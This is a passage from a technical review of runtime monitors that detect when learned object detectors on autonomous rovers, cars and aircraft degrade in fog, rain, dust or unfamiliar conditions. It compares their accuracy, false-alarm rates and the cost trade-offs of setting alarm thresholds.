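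The choice of parameters matters too. The rainfall parameters again include the seed, which the oracle apparently has to estimate even though nobody could work it out from a picture of rain. This may be one reason the rainfall oracles performed poorly.

### How accurate the oracles were

Langford tested Enlil with detectors for KITTI and Waymo images, most of which show clear weather. He simulated fog, lens flare, raindrops on the lens and falling rain, and built archives of 300, 600 and 1,200 contexts for each. He then trained one set of oracles on Enlil's archives and another on randomly drawn contexts, and tested both on separate images with random weather.

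These oracles used different categories from the rover's. The first was a drop of more than 5% in overall recall. The second was a drop of more than 1% in recall for pedestrians when overall recall did not drop by more than 5%, and the third covered everything else. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the oracles classified correctly after training on 1,200 contexts.

| Images and effect | Overall recall falls | Only pedestrian recall falls | Harmless | Mean | Mean with random training |
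|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fog | 98.5 | 90.1 | 76.4 | 88.3 | 63.4 |
| KITTI, lens flare | 85.0 | 75.3 | 84.5 | 81.6 | 70.0 |
| KITTI, raindrop | 89.3 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 85.6 | 77.5 |
| KITTI, rainfall | 89.7 | 73.3 | 27.3 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
| Waymo, fog | 97.8 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| Waymo, lens flare | 80.4 | 40.3 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Waymo, raindrop | 77.0 | 52.8 | 88.4 | 72.8 | 63.3 |
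| Waymo, rainfall | 82.1 | 60.7 | 36.0 | 59.6 | 49.4 |

Guessing would give a mean of about 33%, so all the oracles learned something. Enlil's oracles had the higher mean in every row, but the means are a poor measure of how well an oracle would work as an alarm. They count all three categories equally, whereas a rover's alarm mainly has to detect whether the weather is harmful. An oracle that mistakes one harmful category for the other still raises an alarm.

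Any mistake about harmless weather is a false alarm. The KITTI rainfall oracle recognized only 27.3% of harmless rain and would have raised a false alarm in the other 72.7% of cases. More training contexts did not help, as the oracle recognized 26.5% with an archive of 300. The false-alarm rate was 23.6% for fog on KITTI images and 11.7% for raindrops.

The table gives only an upper limit on how often the oracle missed degradation, because it does not show which wrong category the oracle chose. The limit is low for KITTI fog, where the oracle misclassified 1.5% of cases in the first category and 9.9% in the second. Some of those errors may have been harmless confusions between the two. For lens flare on Waymo images, the oracle could have missed up to 59.7% of the cases in which only pedestrian recall fell. That category is hard to learn partly because its threshold is only 1%, which is five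 people in a set of images with 500 pedestrians.

Enlil's advantage over random sampling is also less clear when the oracles are judged as alarms. In KITTI fog, the randomly trained oracle recognized none of the pedestrian cases, which accounts for its low mean accuracy, but it recognized 93.2% of harmless fog, against 76.4% for Enlil's oracle. It was the better alarm if it put the pedestrian cases in the other harmful category, but a dangerous one if it called them harmless. The published accuracies do not show which it did. Enlil's advantage is more convincing for lens flare, where most random examples were harmless and the randomly trained oracles probably made most of their errors by missing real harm.

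The randomly trained oracles were better at recognizing harmless weather in six of the eight settings, probably because of Enlil's balanced archives. Two thirds of the contexts in those archives are harmful, so an oracle trained on them will tend to predict harm more often than a rover would normally meet it.

The eight settings do not include dust, which MoDALAS has to handle on the rover. Langford used Enlil to simulate dust clouds of varying density and intensity for the rover and plotted the detector's recall in each, but the plot does not show the oracle's accuracy.

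### Simulated and real weather

The main objection to Enlil is that it guards a learned detector with a learned oracle, and trains the oracle on simulated weather. Both parts are serious, though the first is easier to answer. The oracle has a simpler task than the detector, since noticing haze across a whole image should be easier than finding a crouching worker inside it. The oracle also only has to work in the conditions in which the detector fails.

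However, Langford trained a separate oracle for each effect, so the fog oracle was not trained on raindrops, darkness or a mixture of fog and rain.

Langford accepts that results from simulated weather may not carry over to the real world. He recommends Enlil where the difference is insignificant, but developers can only find that out by testing on real weather. He checked only two Waymo photographs with real raindrops on the lens. In both, the oracle located the drop and predicted that the detector might miss something. These results are encouraging, but two successes chosen as a demonstration can't be used to estimate an error rate or how often the oracle raises false alarms.

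Larger tests are difficult because labeled photographs of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the size of Foggy Driving, one of the real test sets, at 101 images. Researchers have responded with better simulators. In real fog, distant objects fade more than near ones, so a realistic simulator has to estimate how far away each part of the scene is. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, calculate the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance *d* as

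t = exp(−0.06 · s · d)

where *s* is the intensity of the fog from 0 to 1. If *d* is in meters, then in the thickest fog about 55% of the light arrives from an object 10 meters away, but only 5% from one at 50 meters.

An oracle trained on simulated fog might learn to recognize the simulator's artifacts, so it could score well on simulated fog and fail in real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, report that existing fog simulators leave structural artifacts and color biases in the images. In one experiment, they trained a detector on simulated fog and then on real foggy images, which would be a sensible way to train an oracle too. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of fog, advises validating any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

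Simulation can also direct attention to the wrong conditions. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) tested a detector on BDD100K, a collection of real dashboard-camera images labeled by weather and time of day. For vehicles, the difference between its performance on clear days and in daytime rain, snow or overcast weather was about the size of the measurement noise. At night the difference was roughly four times as large or more. The rain labels do not distinguish drizzle from a storm, and there were too few foggy images to draw any conclusion about fog. Still, darkness, which is not among Langford's four effects, looks like the first condition to simulate. Developers can easily neglect it because the large datasets they use for training consist mostly of clear daytime scenes (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear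 Weather?*, 2026).

### Mapping the limits of a detector

Several groups have worked on the same problem since Langford's dissertation. Li and colleagues improved the search. Enlil collects varied examples within each category, whereas their system, ALONSO, looks for the boundary at which a detector stops being good enough. They required an F1 score of at least 0.65 for vehicles. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and is high only if both are.)

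Nine levels each of fog, darkness and rain give 729 combinations to test. ALONSO tests a few and fits a statistical model that estimates the score for each of the others and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then tests the combination whose result should most help to classify the others as passing or failing. For the sets of three effects in which the detector passed in some conditions and failed in others, ALONSO stopped after an average of 69 tests. In 188 of 190 runs, the error rates for failures predicted to pass and for passes predicted to fail were both within 5% by then. In each of the other two runs, it missed one failing combination, out of six in one case and thirteen in the other.

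Li and colleagues also found that the boundary is specific to each detector. When they used one detector's boundary to predict another's failures, the error rate rose from about 1% to 34.5%. In fairly thick fog and near-darkness, the detector with the best score in clear conditions was the only one of three to fall below the requirement. So if developers replace or retrain the rover's detector, they should rebuild its oracle too. This reduces the appeal of run-time assurance, since one advantage Hobbs and colleagues list is that engineers don't have to recheck the safety mechanism after every update to the main controller.

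Predicting the boundary for a new scene is harder. ALONSO used only a clear image of the scene and earlier results from the same drive, and its predictions of whether the detector would pass were correct for 77.8% of weather conditions. Four tests on the new scene raised this to 82.0% and reduced the share of real failures that it wrongly predicted as passes from 22.2% to 16.1%. Those tests require someone to label the objects in the scene, so a rover could not run them while driving, but developers could run them when preparing a site. All the weather was simulated, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route.

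### Predicting recall from one image

DOBI, by Becker and colleagues, is the closest successor to the behavior oracle. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports the objects that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more objects but produces more false detections. DOBI predicts the detector's recall, precision and false detections at every threshold, so developers can later choose the limits for slowing or stopping without retraining DOBI. It bases its predictions on the detector's internal activity, not directly on the camera image.

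Becker and colleagues trained DOBI for a person detector on images with 17 kinds of simulated degradation, including fog, snow, blur and noise. On new images with the same kinds of degradation, its average error in predicting the detector's trade-off between precision and recall was 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average behavior. Combining predictions from 32 separate images reduced DOBI's error to 0.044. A rover could combine video frames in the same way, though it would probably gain less because successive frames are similar.

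These predictions can also be used to adjust the detector itself, which MoDALAS does not do. When Becker and colleagues let DOBI choose the threshold for each image, recall across all conditions rose from 51.2% to 56.6%, and false detections rose from about one in every seven images to one in every three. That trade-off might well be acceptable for a slow rover. However, the raw predictions were not safe to use as limits. When the researchers set a limit of one false detection in ten images, DOBI exceeded it in about 10 of 18 conditions. It met the limit in all 18 only after they calibrated it on labeled images.

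To see how DOBI would cope with something new, Becker and colleagues left one kind of degradation out of its training and then tested it on that kind. They did this three times:

| Degradation left out | DOBI's error | Error when always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (random speckling) | 0.085 | 0.229 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 |
| Glass blur (as if through textured glass) | 0.161 | 0.099 |

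DOBI transferred well to noise and fairly well to fog, but on glass blur it did worse than a prediction that ignored the image. Testing only on noise and fog would not have revealed this, which is a good reason for developers to hold out as many kinds of degradation as they can, one at a time, when they test an oracle.

The results on real images are more modest. Becker and colleagues trained new versions of DOBI on BDD100K, defining conditions by time of day and type of road. For vehicles, the average error fell from 0.068 to 0.031. But a simple monitor that used only measures of brightness reached 0.037, so most of the benefit came from telling day from night. For people on city streets at night, DOBI's error was 0.036, worse than the 0.021 that always predicting the average would have given. Both training and test images came from BDD100K, so the experiment does not show how a monitor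 trained on simulated weather would do on real roads.

### Predicting missed objects in a single frame

Other researchers predict whether the detector has missed any objects in the current frame, which is closer to what the rover needs. They usually measure success by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a random frame with a missed object than to a random frame without one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

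*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines activity from several layers of the detector. With two detectors, its monitor reached an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.84 on KITTI, but only 0.80 and 0.72 on BDD100K, which has more varied roads and weather. Half of Langford's results also come from KITTI, so they may similarly overstate the oracles' performance.

For lidar, the best result that Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati report in *TRIM* (2026) is lower still. They tested their monitor on recordings of real drives and counted a frame as a failure if the detector missed any road user in a strip 50 meters long and 11 meters wide ahead of the car. Using the last four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the failures, the monitor raised false alarms in 76% of the good frames. About 15% of frames contained a failure, so it would have raised an alarm in roughly 79% of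 all frames. When set to catch half of the failures, it still raised false alarms in 24% of the good frames.

Enlil's oracles faced an easier test than these monitors, so the comparison doesn't show that the monitors are worse. A raindrop's average effect on recall is much easier to predict than whether a detector has missed a particular cyclist, and Langford tested the oracles only on weather from the simulator used to train them. But safety ultimately depends on individual misses, which nobody can yet predict reliably on real roads from the detector's own activity.

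A monitor that relies on the detector's activity may share its blind spots. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, try to avoid this by adding DINO, a large vision network trained separately on a wide range of images. Their monitor learns to produce similar summaries from the two networks when the detector has found every person in an image, and treats a disagreement as a sign of failure. They set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. Among the images it accepted, the detector's recall for people was 84.5%, compared with 64.3% for all images.

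That is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about 15% of the people in images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, recall on accepted images was 71.4%. Three standard methods for spotting unfamiliar images gave 67% to 68%, so the monitor was only slightly better than them in bad weather.

Predictions become more dependable when they cover many images. *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy on sets of 250 unlabeled images. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and discards all but the best, and the method uses the discarded boxes as evidence. A high-confidence detection is probably right if many high-confidence boxes cluster around it, whereas a low-confidence detection surrounded by even lower-confidence boxes in the same place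 is probably a mistake.

They fitted their formula on artificially altered images and tested it on unaltered images from a held-out dataset. Its predictions were typically off by about 5 percentage points for vehicles and under 4 for pedestrians, on a standard accuracy score that ranged from near 0 to about 40%. The method is too slow to stop a rover in front of a worker, but the operators could run it on each day's recordings to learn whether the detector was getting worse at a site, without paying anyone to label the images.

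## Choosing among other kinds of monitor

Developers can train a behavior oracle only on conditions they have thought to simulate. Several other kinds of monitor need no examples of failure. Some test whether an image is unlike the training data, while others use the detector's uncertainty, a second sensor, earlier frames or the state of the camera. They differ widely in the resources they need, and each misses failures that another would catch.

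### Tests for unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input differs from the training data. The simplest tests measure a few properties of the whole image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for a detector that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test calculates brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edge detail. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.

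Other tests use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds strange images less accurately than familiar ones, so the reconstruction error measures how strange an image is. A third approach uses the internal activity of the monitored network. One such method, Outside-the-Box, records the range of this activity on training images and rejects any input that produces activity outside that range.

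All these tests try to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but there is no obvious boundary between the two. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that was right 93.7% of the time on ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at double the brightness and 37.9% at four times the brightness. A monitor that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

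### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should look for wrong outputs rather than unusual inputs, because a network can classify an unusual image correctly and still get a familiar one wrong.

They tested how much a perfect out-of-distribution detector would help. They knew which test images came from the same source as the training data, so they simulated the detector by rejecting all the others. They did this for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks, which made 54 combinations. In 18 of these, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object that the classifier had never learned, so all its answers to them were wrong. In at least half of these 18 combinations, which should be the easiest for the detector, it still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because it accepted every mistake on a familiar image. With blurred, pixelated or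 brightened images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

The share of errors that an out-of-distribution detector misses depends on how often unfamiliar images occur, and they may be rare on a real machine. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect detector catches 1,000 of 1,050 errors, or 95%. If only 10 images in 1,000 are unfamiliar, it catches 10 of about 60 errors, or about 17%.

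*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets. It scored them from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing, and concluded that overall they were no more accurate than guessing. A single monitor's score could vary widely between datasets. An autoencoder scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. On ordinary images, every monitor made the system worse. The traffic-sign classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers.

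That classifier was tiny by current standards, but newer results for an object detector are similar. Zimmermann and colleagues used three standard out-of-distribution tests to predict whether a detector had missed a person in ordinary photographs. The tests had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing. A monitor they trained on examples of misses reached 0.93. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the monitor had those examples, but it shows that the tests are no replacement for a monitor trained on failures.

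There is still a good argument for rejecting unfamiliar images, even those the detector gets right. Developers have no test results for such images, so they have no grounds for relying on the detector when it processes them. A test for unfamiliar images may also react to a condition that nobody simulated.

Developers usually fit these monitors to all the training images, including some images that the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving these images out raised the share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

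### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on their runway detector, using 2,212 synthetic images. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the approved approach path, the second tested the four image properties, and the third compared the detector's internal activity with its activity during correct detections. The table gives each result as a percentage of all images.

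| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Approach path | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal activity | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. The internal-activity monitor did best relative to the number of images it rejected, catching nearly twice as many errors as rejecting that many at random would have.

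The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the images. With heavy random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-property test caught all of these errors, while the internal-activity monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. Noise also disturbs the detector's internal activity, which may be why a monitor that depends on it did so badly. In heavy fog, the image-property test caught nearly all the errors, but it rejected 95% of all images, though the detector was right on 71%. With a moderate frosted blur, it caught only about one error in six. Dario and colleagues recommend running the image-property test first to remove grossly abnormal images, then using internal activity to judge the rest. They also conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

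### Uncertainty and disagreement

Using the detector's own confidence scores adds almost no overhead. The scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Developers can calibrate scores on labeled images, but the calibration may not hold in conditions missing from those images. Ferreira and colleagues warn that a network can be wrong even at 100% confidence.

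A more basic problem for a rover is that only the objects a detector reports have scores. If the detector misses a worker completely, that worker has no score at all, not a low one.

Running several networks together can reveal some of these misses. If two of five detectors report a person and three do not, the disagreement is a reason to slow the rover down. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs only one trained network, runs that network several times with different parts switched off at random. Both methods multiply the computation, so five detectors need about five times as much as one. They also depend on the networks making different mistakes. Five detectors trained on the same clear-day images could all miss the same worker in dust, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that no one was there.

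### Monitors that use large vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues also tried replacing DINO, the large vision network in their monitor, with CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained on images paired with text. The choice made little difference. When the monitor was set to reject 5% of good images, the detector's recall for people in the accepted images was 85.1% with DINO, 84.8% with SigLIP and 84.5% with CLIP.

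None of the three helped much on very unusual images. On a collection of cartoons, sketches, paintings and bad-weather photographs, the detector's average recall was 29.1% overall and 34.2% on the images the DINO-based monitor accepted. The monitor therefore accepted many images in which the detector had missed people. Running a second large network also takes time, and Zimmermann and colleagues leave measuring that delay to future work.

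CLIP can compare an image with a written description, so developers might also use language to look for "a cloud of dust" without collecting pictures of one. The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes work by Greer and Trivedi that uses representations combining images and language to monitor autonomous cars.

Researchers are also building monitors for robots whose controller is a large model that turns images and instructions into movements. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) reads the internal activity of such a model. In 600 simulated attempts at tasks, its AUROC was 0.909 for predicting which attempts would fail, but 0.788 when the researchers scored it on individual moments. The lower figure matters more for a rover that has to stop in time.

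### Conformal methods

Most of these monitors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. Conformal methods set the limit using ordinary images that developers keep out of training. The monitor calculates a strangeness score for each held-out image, such as its reconstruction error. For a new image, it then calculates

p = (held-out images that score at least as high) / (all held-out images)

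If only 29 of 5,841 held-out images score at least as high as a new image, the new image has a *p* of about 0.005. If developers reject every image with a *p* below 0.01, they will reject about 1% of ordinary images. This rate holds whatever the scores measure, as long as the new images come from the same source as the held-out ones.

A conformal monitor's guarantee limits false alarms but not missed degradation, because a degraded image may get a normal score. How much degradation the monitor catches depends entirely on how well its score separates degraded images from normal ones.

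Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a test on airport images from Boeing. The training and held-out images showed airplanes and ground vehicles, and images of people served as the unknown class. On 3,249 images of known objects and 1,135 of people, the monitor's AUROC was about 0.85.

One odd frame is weak evidence, so Koutsoukos combines the *p* values from several frames into one number:

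M = ∫₀¹ ∏ ε · pₖ^(ε−1) dε

The product covers the last *N* frames, and *M* grows when many of their *p* values are small. Ten frames that each have a *p* of 0.5 give an *M* of about 0.2, while ten that each have a *p* of 0.05 give about 2,100. If the frames were independent and came from the same source as the held-out images, *M* would exceed 100 in at most 1% of windows.

Video frames are not independent, however. When one frame is slightly odd, perhaps because a yellow truck fills the view, the next nine will probably be odd in the same way, and *M* could pass 2,000 on effectively one piece of evidence. Koutsoukos recognizes the problem and assumes that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise. That may be reasonable for a camera that records much faster than the scene changes, but developers should measure the false-alarm rate on real video before relying on the theoretical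 one.

### Other sensors and earlier frames

A second sensor can reveal an object the detector missed, even when the detector's output shows no sign of the error. If the rover's camera detects nothing in its path but its lidar measures an object two meters ahead, the rover should slow down without waiting to identify it. The software that compares the two sensors' outputs can be simple enough to verify.

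A second sensor can check a learned component's estimate of distance, but often not its identification of an object. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an image classifier's answer usually can't be confirmed without another learned component. A lidar can confirm that something is standing beside the road, but not that it is a stop sign. The camera and lidar also need to fail for different reasons, but thick dust can block both. Thin dust may reflect enough laser light to look like an object to the lidar.

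Comparing each frame with earlier ones provides another check and takes little extra computation. At ten frames a second, a worker walking at 1.5 m/s moves 15 centimeters between frames and the rover moves 3 centimeters. A worker who disappears from the middle of the picture in that time is probably still there, unless there was something to step behind. The software can also check whether a bounding box suddenly changes size or label. But these checks miss the longest failures, because a worker whom the detector never finds causes no change in its output between frames. Tests of a lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that learned monitors may also gain little from extra frames.

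### Camera health and NASA's runway rules

Some conditions are easy to measure directly. Software can check whether the camera is sending images, whether they are too dark or blurred, and whether dirt covers part of the lens. Such checks can be competitive. The brightness monitor, for example, nearly matched DOBI for vehicles.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a system that combines checks like these with rules about an aircraft's movement. The system, developed at NASA's Ames Research Center, monitors an uncrewed aircraft that steers along a runway using a camera on its wing. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and which way it is pointing.

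Before operation, a program called SYSAI runs the whole system in a flight simulator, at about three minutes a run. It fits a statistical model to the results and chooses further tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. Engineers turn the boundary into rules, and a second program, R2U2, checks the rules while the aircraft moves. One of them is

¬□[10 s] (error > limit AND heading > 0)

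This means the aircraft must not be both too far to the right and pointing further right for ten seconds in a row. Other rules require that the network's output not freeze or jump around. The rules allow short violations to avoid too many false alarms.

The simulations showed that the aircraft's own shadow on the runway caused the network to make errors in the afternoon, because it had been trained on images recorded at 9:00. A rule therefore allows the system to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. The check is easy to run, but performance already drops after 14:00, and shadows also change with the season and the direction of the runway. A rule based on the sun's position would be safer.

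SYSAI also compared two networks with simulated dirt on the lens. One was better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. The other was less sensitive to dirt in those places, so R2U2 can switch to that network when it detects dirt there.

The rule about drifting to the right has a serious gap, because its values come from the network it is supposed to check. If the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centerline, the aircraft can roll off the runway without violating the rule. The system compares the network's estimate with the navigation system's position only at the start. Repeating that comparison throughout the run would help, and ordinary satellite positioning might be accurate enough, since the analysis used a limit of 40 feet. He and Schumann do not report how often their rules catch failures or raise false alarms.

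### Combining confidence from several monitors

A machine with several monitors needs a way to combine their results. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues suggest starting from the safety proof, which depends on assumptions such as a limit on the error in a distance estimate. Each monitor estimates the probability that one assumption currently holds, and a logical formula determines which assumptions matter.

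One example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. If the vehicle has detected an obstacle, the proof depends on the obstacle being real and the measured distance being accurate. If it has detected none, the proof depends on it not having missed one. Checking only the assumptions that the proof depends on in the current situation avoids needless alarms.

The published formula swaps two of these conditions. It checks for missed obstacles when the vehicle has detected an obstacle, and for false detections when it has not. A vehicle using the formula as printed would therefore not check for a missed obstacle when its path appeared clear, which is when that check is needed. The explanation in the text is correct, so the swap is probably a slip, but it would be dangerous in working software.

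Combining the probabilities is also hard because the assumptions may depend on each other. Suppose five assumptions each hold with a probability of 0.95. If they are independent, all five hold with a probability of 0.77. If murky water tends to break them all at once, the figure could be as high as 0.95. In the worst case, where no two fail together, it is 0.75. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to model these dependencies. Their position paper reports no measurements, but a cautious designer could already use the worst-case figure, which is easy to calculate and needs no such model. That figure becomes less useful as the number of assumptions grows, and with twenty at 0.95 each it would be zero.

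### Contextual monitors

Instead of examining each image, a monitor can learn which conditions a component handles well. Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, do this for a car with up to 15 learned controllers. The context includes the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection and the distance to the car ahead. For a controller *c* in context *x*, the monitor estimates the probability of a safety violation as

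P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ_c · x))

where θ_c is a list of weights for that controller. The monitor chooses the controller with the lowest probability. If even that one is too risky, it switches to a slower fail-safe controller.

The monitor learns the weights from simulated drives. After each batch, it simulates the combinations of controller and context for which its estimates are least certain. This makes better use of 1,000 drives than choosing them at random, at least in the harder of two scenarios.

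One scenario tested steering in a city, and the other added pedestrians and collisions. When each controller had learned from a different context, a car that averaged their outputs broke the safety requirement in more than half of the steering drives and almost 90% of the drives with pedestrians. The contextual monitor cut those failures to as little as 20% and 30% of drives, with a 30% rate of unnecessary switches to the fail-safe. When every controller had learned from all the contexts, averaging was slightly better than the monitor for steering, unless the monitor could use the fail-safe.

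After *T* drives, the gap between the learned monitor and the best possible monitor of its type is mathematically guaranteed to be at most a constant times log(*T*)/√*T*. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 drives reduces this bound by more than half. The guarantee assumes that the formula above describes the true risk. Even the best monitor of this type may be unsafe if no controller can handle the conditions.

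Choosing a controller takes only 4.5 microseconds, so this is one of the fastest monitors once the context is known. But a real car must detect whether it is raining, and any error in detection directly affects the choice of controller. The rover has the same problem with dust.

### Matching the monitor to the problem

Some monitors need more computation than a system can spare. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, monitoring took about 96% of the processing time, although the share would probably be smaller with a larger network. For the rover, it makes sense to begin with camera-health rules and a comparison with lidar, because both need little computation and are easy to inspect. A behavior oracle can then cover the weather its developers expect, and a test for unfamiliar images can cover some of the conditions they didn't anticipate. The table lists what each monitor guarantees, and none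 of them guarantees that the machine is safe.

| Condition | Suitable monitor | Computing needed | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty lens, darkness or camera fault | Camera-health rules | Very low | Engineers can verify the rules, but not that they cover every fault |
| Unforeseen change to the whole image | Image properties | Low | None; developers measure the error rates |
| Unfamiliar object or scene | Conformal test with an autoencoder | About one extra network | Limited false alarms if ordinary images resemble the held-out ones; no limit on misses |
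| Missed person in ordinary conditions | Monitor trained on the detector's failures | Low, or high with a large vision model | None; developers measure the error rates |
| Missed object that another sensor can measure | Comparison with lidar or radar | Low, plus the sensor | Engineers can verify the comparison; protection depends on the sensors failing separately |
| Flickering or jumping detections | Consistency over time | Very low | Engineers can verify the rules, but lasting misses do not violate them |
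| Scene that different networks interpret differently | Several networks | Several times that of one detector | None from disagreement alone |
| Known conditions that suit different controllers | Contextual monitor | Microseconds, plus measuring the context | Limited gap from the best monitor of the same type, if the risk formula holds |

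## Setting alarm thresholds and allowing enough time to respond

Developers have to choose the threshold for the monitor score at which the machine slows down or stops. A lower threshold catches more degradation but raises more false alarms. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but the machine keeps moving in the meantime.

### What each error costs

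The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on what the machine does. Hobbs and colleagues compare elevators with Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground. An elevator door that closes on someone can injure them, while a false alarm only sends passengers to the stairs, so designers accept many false alarms. The requirements for Auto GCAS, by contrast, put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions". One pilot said that a single false fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up for no reason, would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

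In a 1995 study, the Auto GCAS developers measured what pilots would tolerate by having them fly toward the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

A false alarm can also be dangerous in itself. For its taxiing demonstration, Collins Aerospace listed two safety requirements: keeping the aircraft on the runway or taxiway, and minimizing unnecessary stops on the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

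If developers can put rough costs on the two errors, the threshold follows. Suppose a missed degradation costs *M*, a false alarm costs *F*, and the detector is degraded with probability *p*. An alarm reduces the expected cost when

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the rover should slow down whenever *p* exceeds 1%. *M* depends on the whole system, including the rover's speed and how often people cross its path, so two sites may need different thresholds for the same detector.

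The lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues shows how quickly this trade-off can become unattractive. About 15% of their frames contained a missed road user, and they measured false alarms at several settings. The table converts their rates to counts per 1,000 frames.

| Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 | – |
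| 80% | 31 | 425 | 5 |
| 90% | 15 | 544 | 8 |
| 95% | 8 | 643 | 13 |

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the 90% setting is the best of the four. If a miss is 100 times as harmful, it is best to treat every frame as a failure. The car would then always drive slowly, and the monitor would serve no purpose.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated the full cost of alarms for simulated robot arms. In their main cost model, an alarm makes the arm stop and start its task again. A correct alarm saves the time the arm would have spent on a failing attempt, and a false one costs a reset and another attempt. The monitor breaks even when its false-alarm rate per successful attempt is

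f* = p / (1 − p) · d · S / L

Here *p* is the share of attempts that fail, *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, *S* is the saving from each failure caught, and *L* is the loss from each false alarm. For one controller, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 87.9% of the failures. It caught them so late that *S* was only about 0.09 of a reset, while *L* was about 1.24 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 1%, but the actual rate was 7.25%, so the arm would have done better without the monitor. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3% on the two main test sets.

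These failures wasted only time, because every failed attempt ended at a time limit. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the break-even rate would rise to about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth having. If a failure could kill someone, the acceptable rate would be far higher, as long as the alarm came early enough to prevent the harm.

Developers also need to check that a threshold behaves as intended on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate. On new attempts, one monitor had a rate of 7.25% and another averaged 26.5%.

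### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with good accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms if degradation is rare. For example, Langford's raindrop oracle has a detection rate of 89.3% and a false alarm rate of 11.7% on KITTI images. If these are treated as rates per frame and 1% of frames are degraded, about 93% of alarms would be false.

Of 10,000 frames, 100 are degraded, and the monitor catches about 89 of them. It also flags about 1,158 of the 9,900 sound frames, so only about 7% of its 1,247 alarms are real. At ten frames a second, it would raise more than one false alarm every second.

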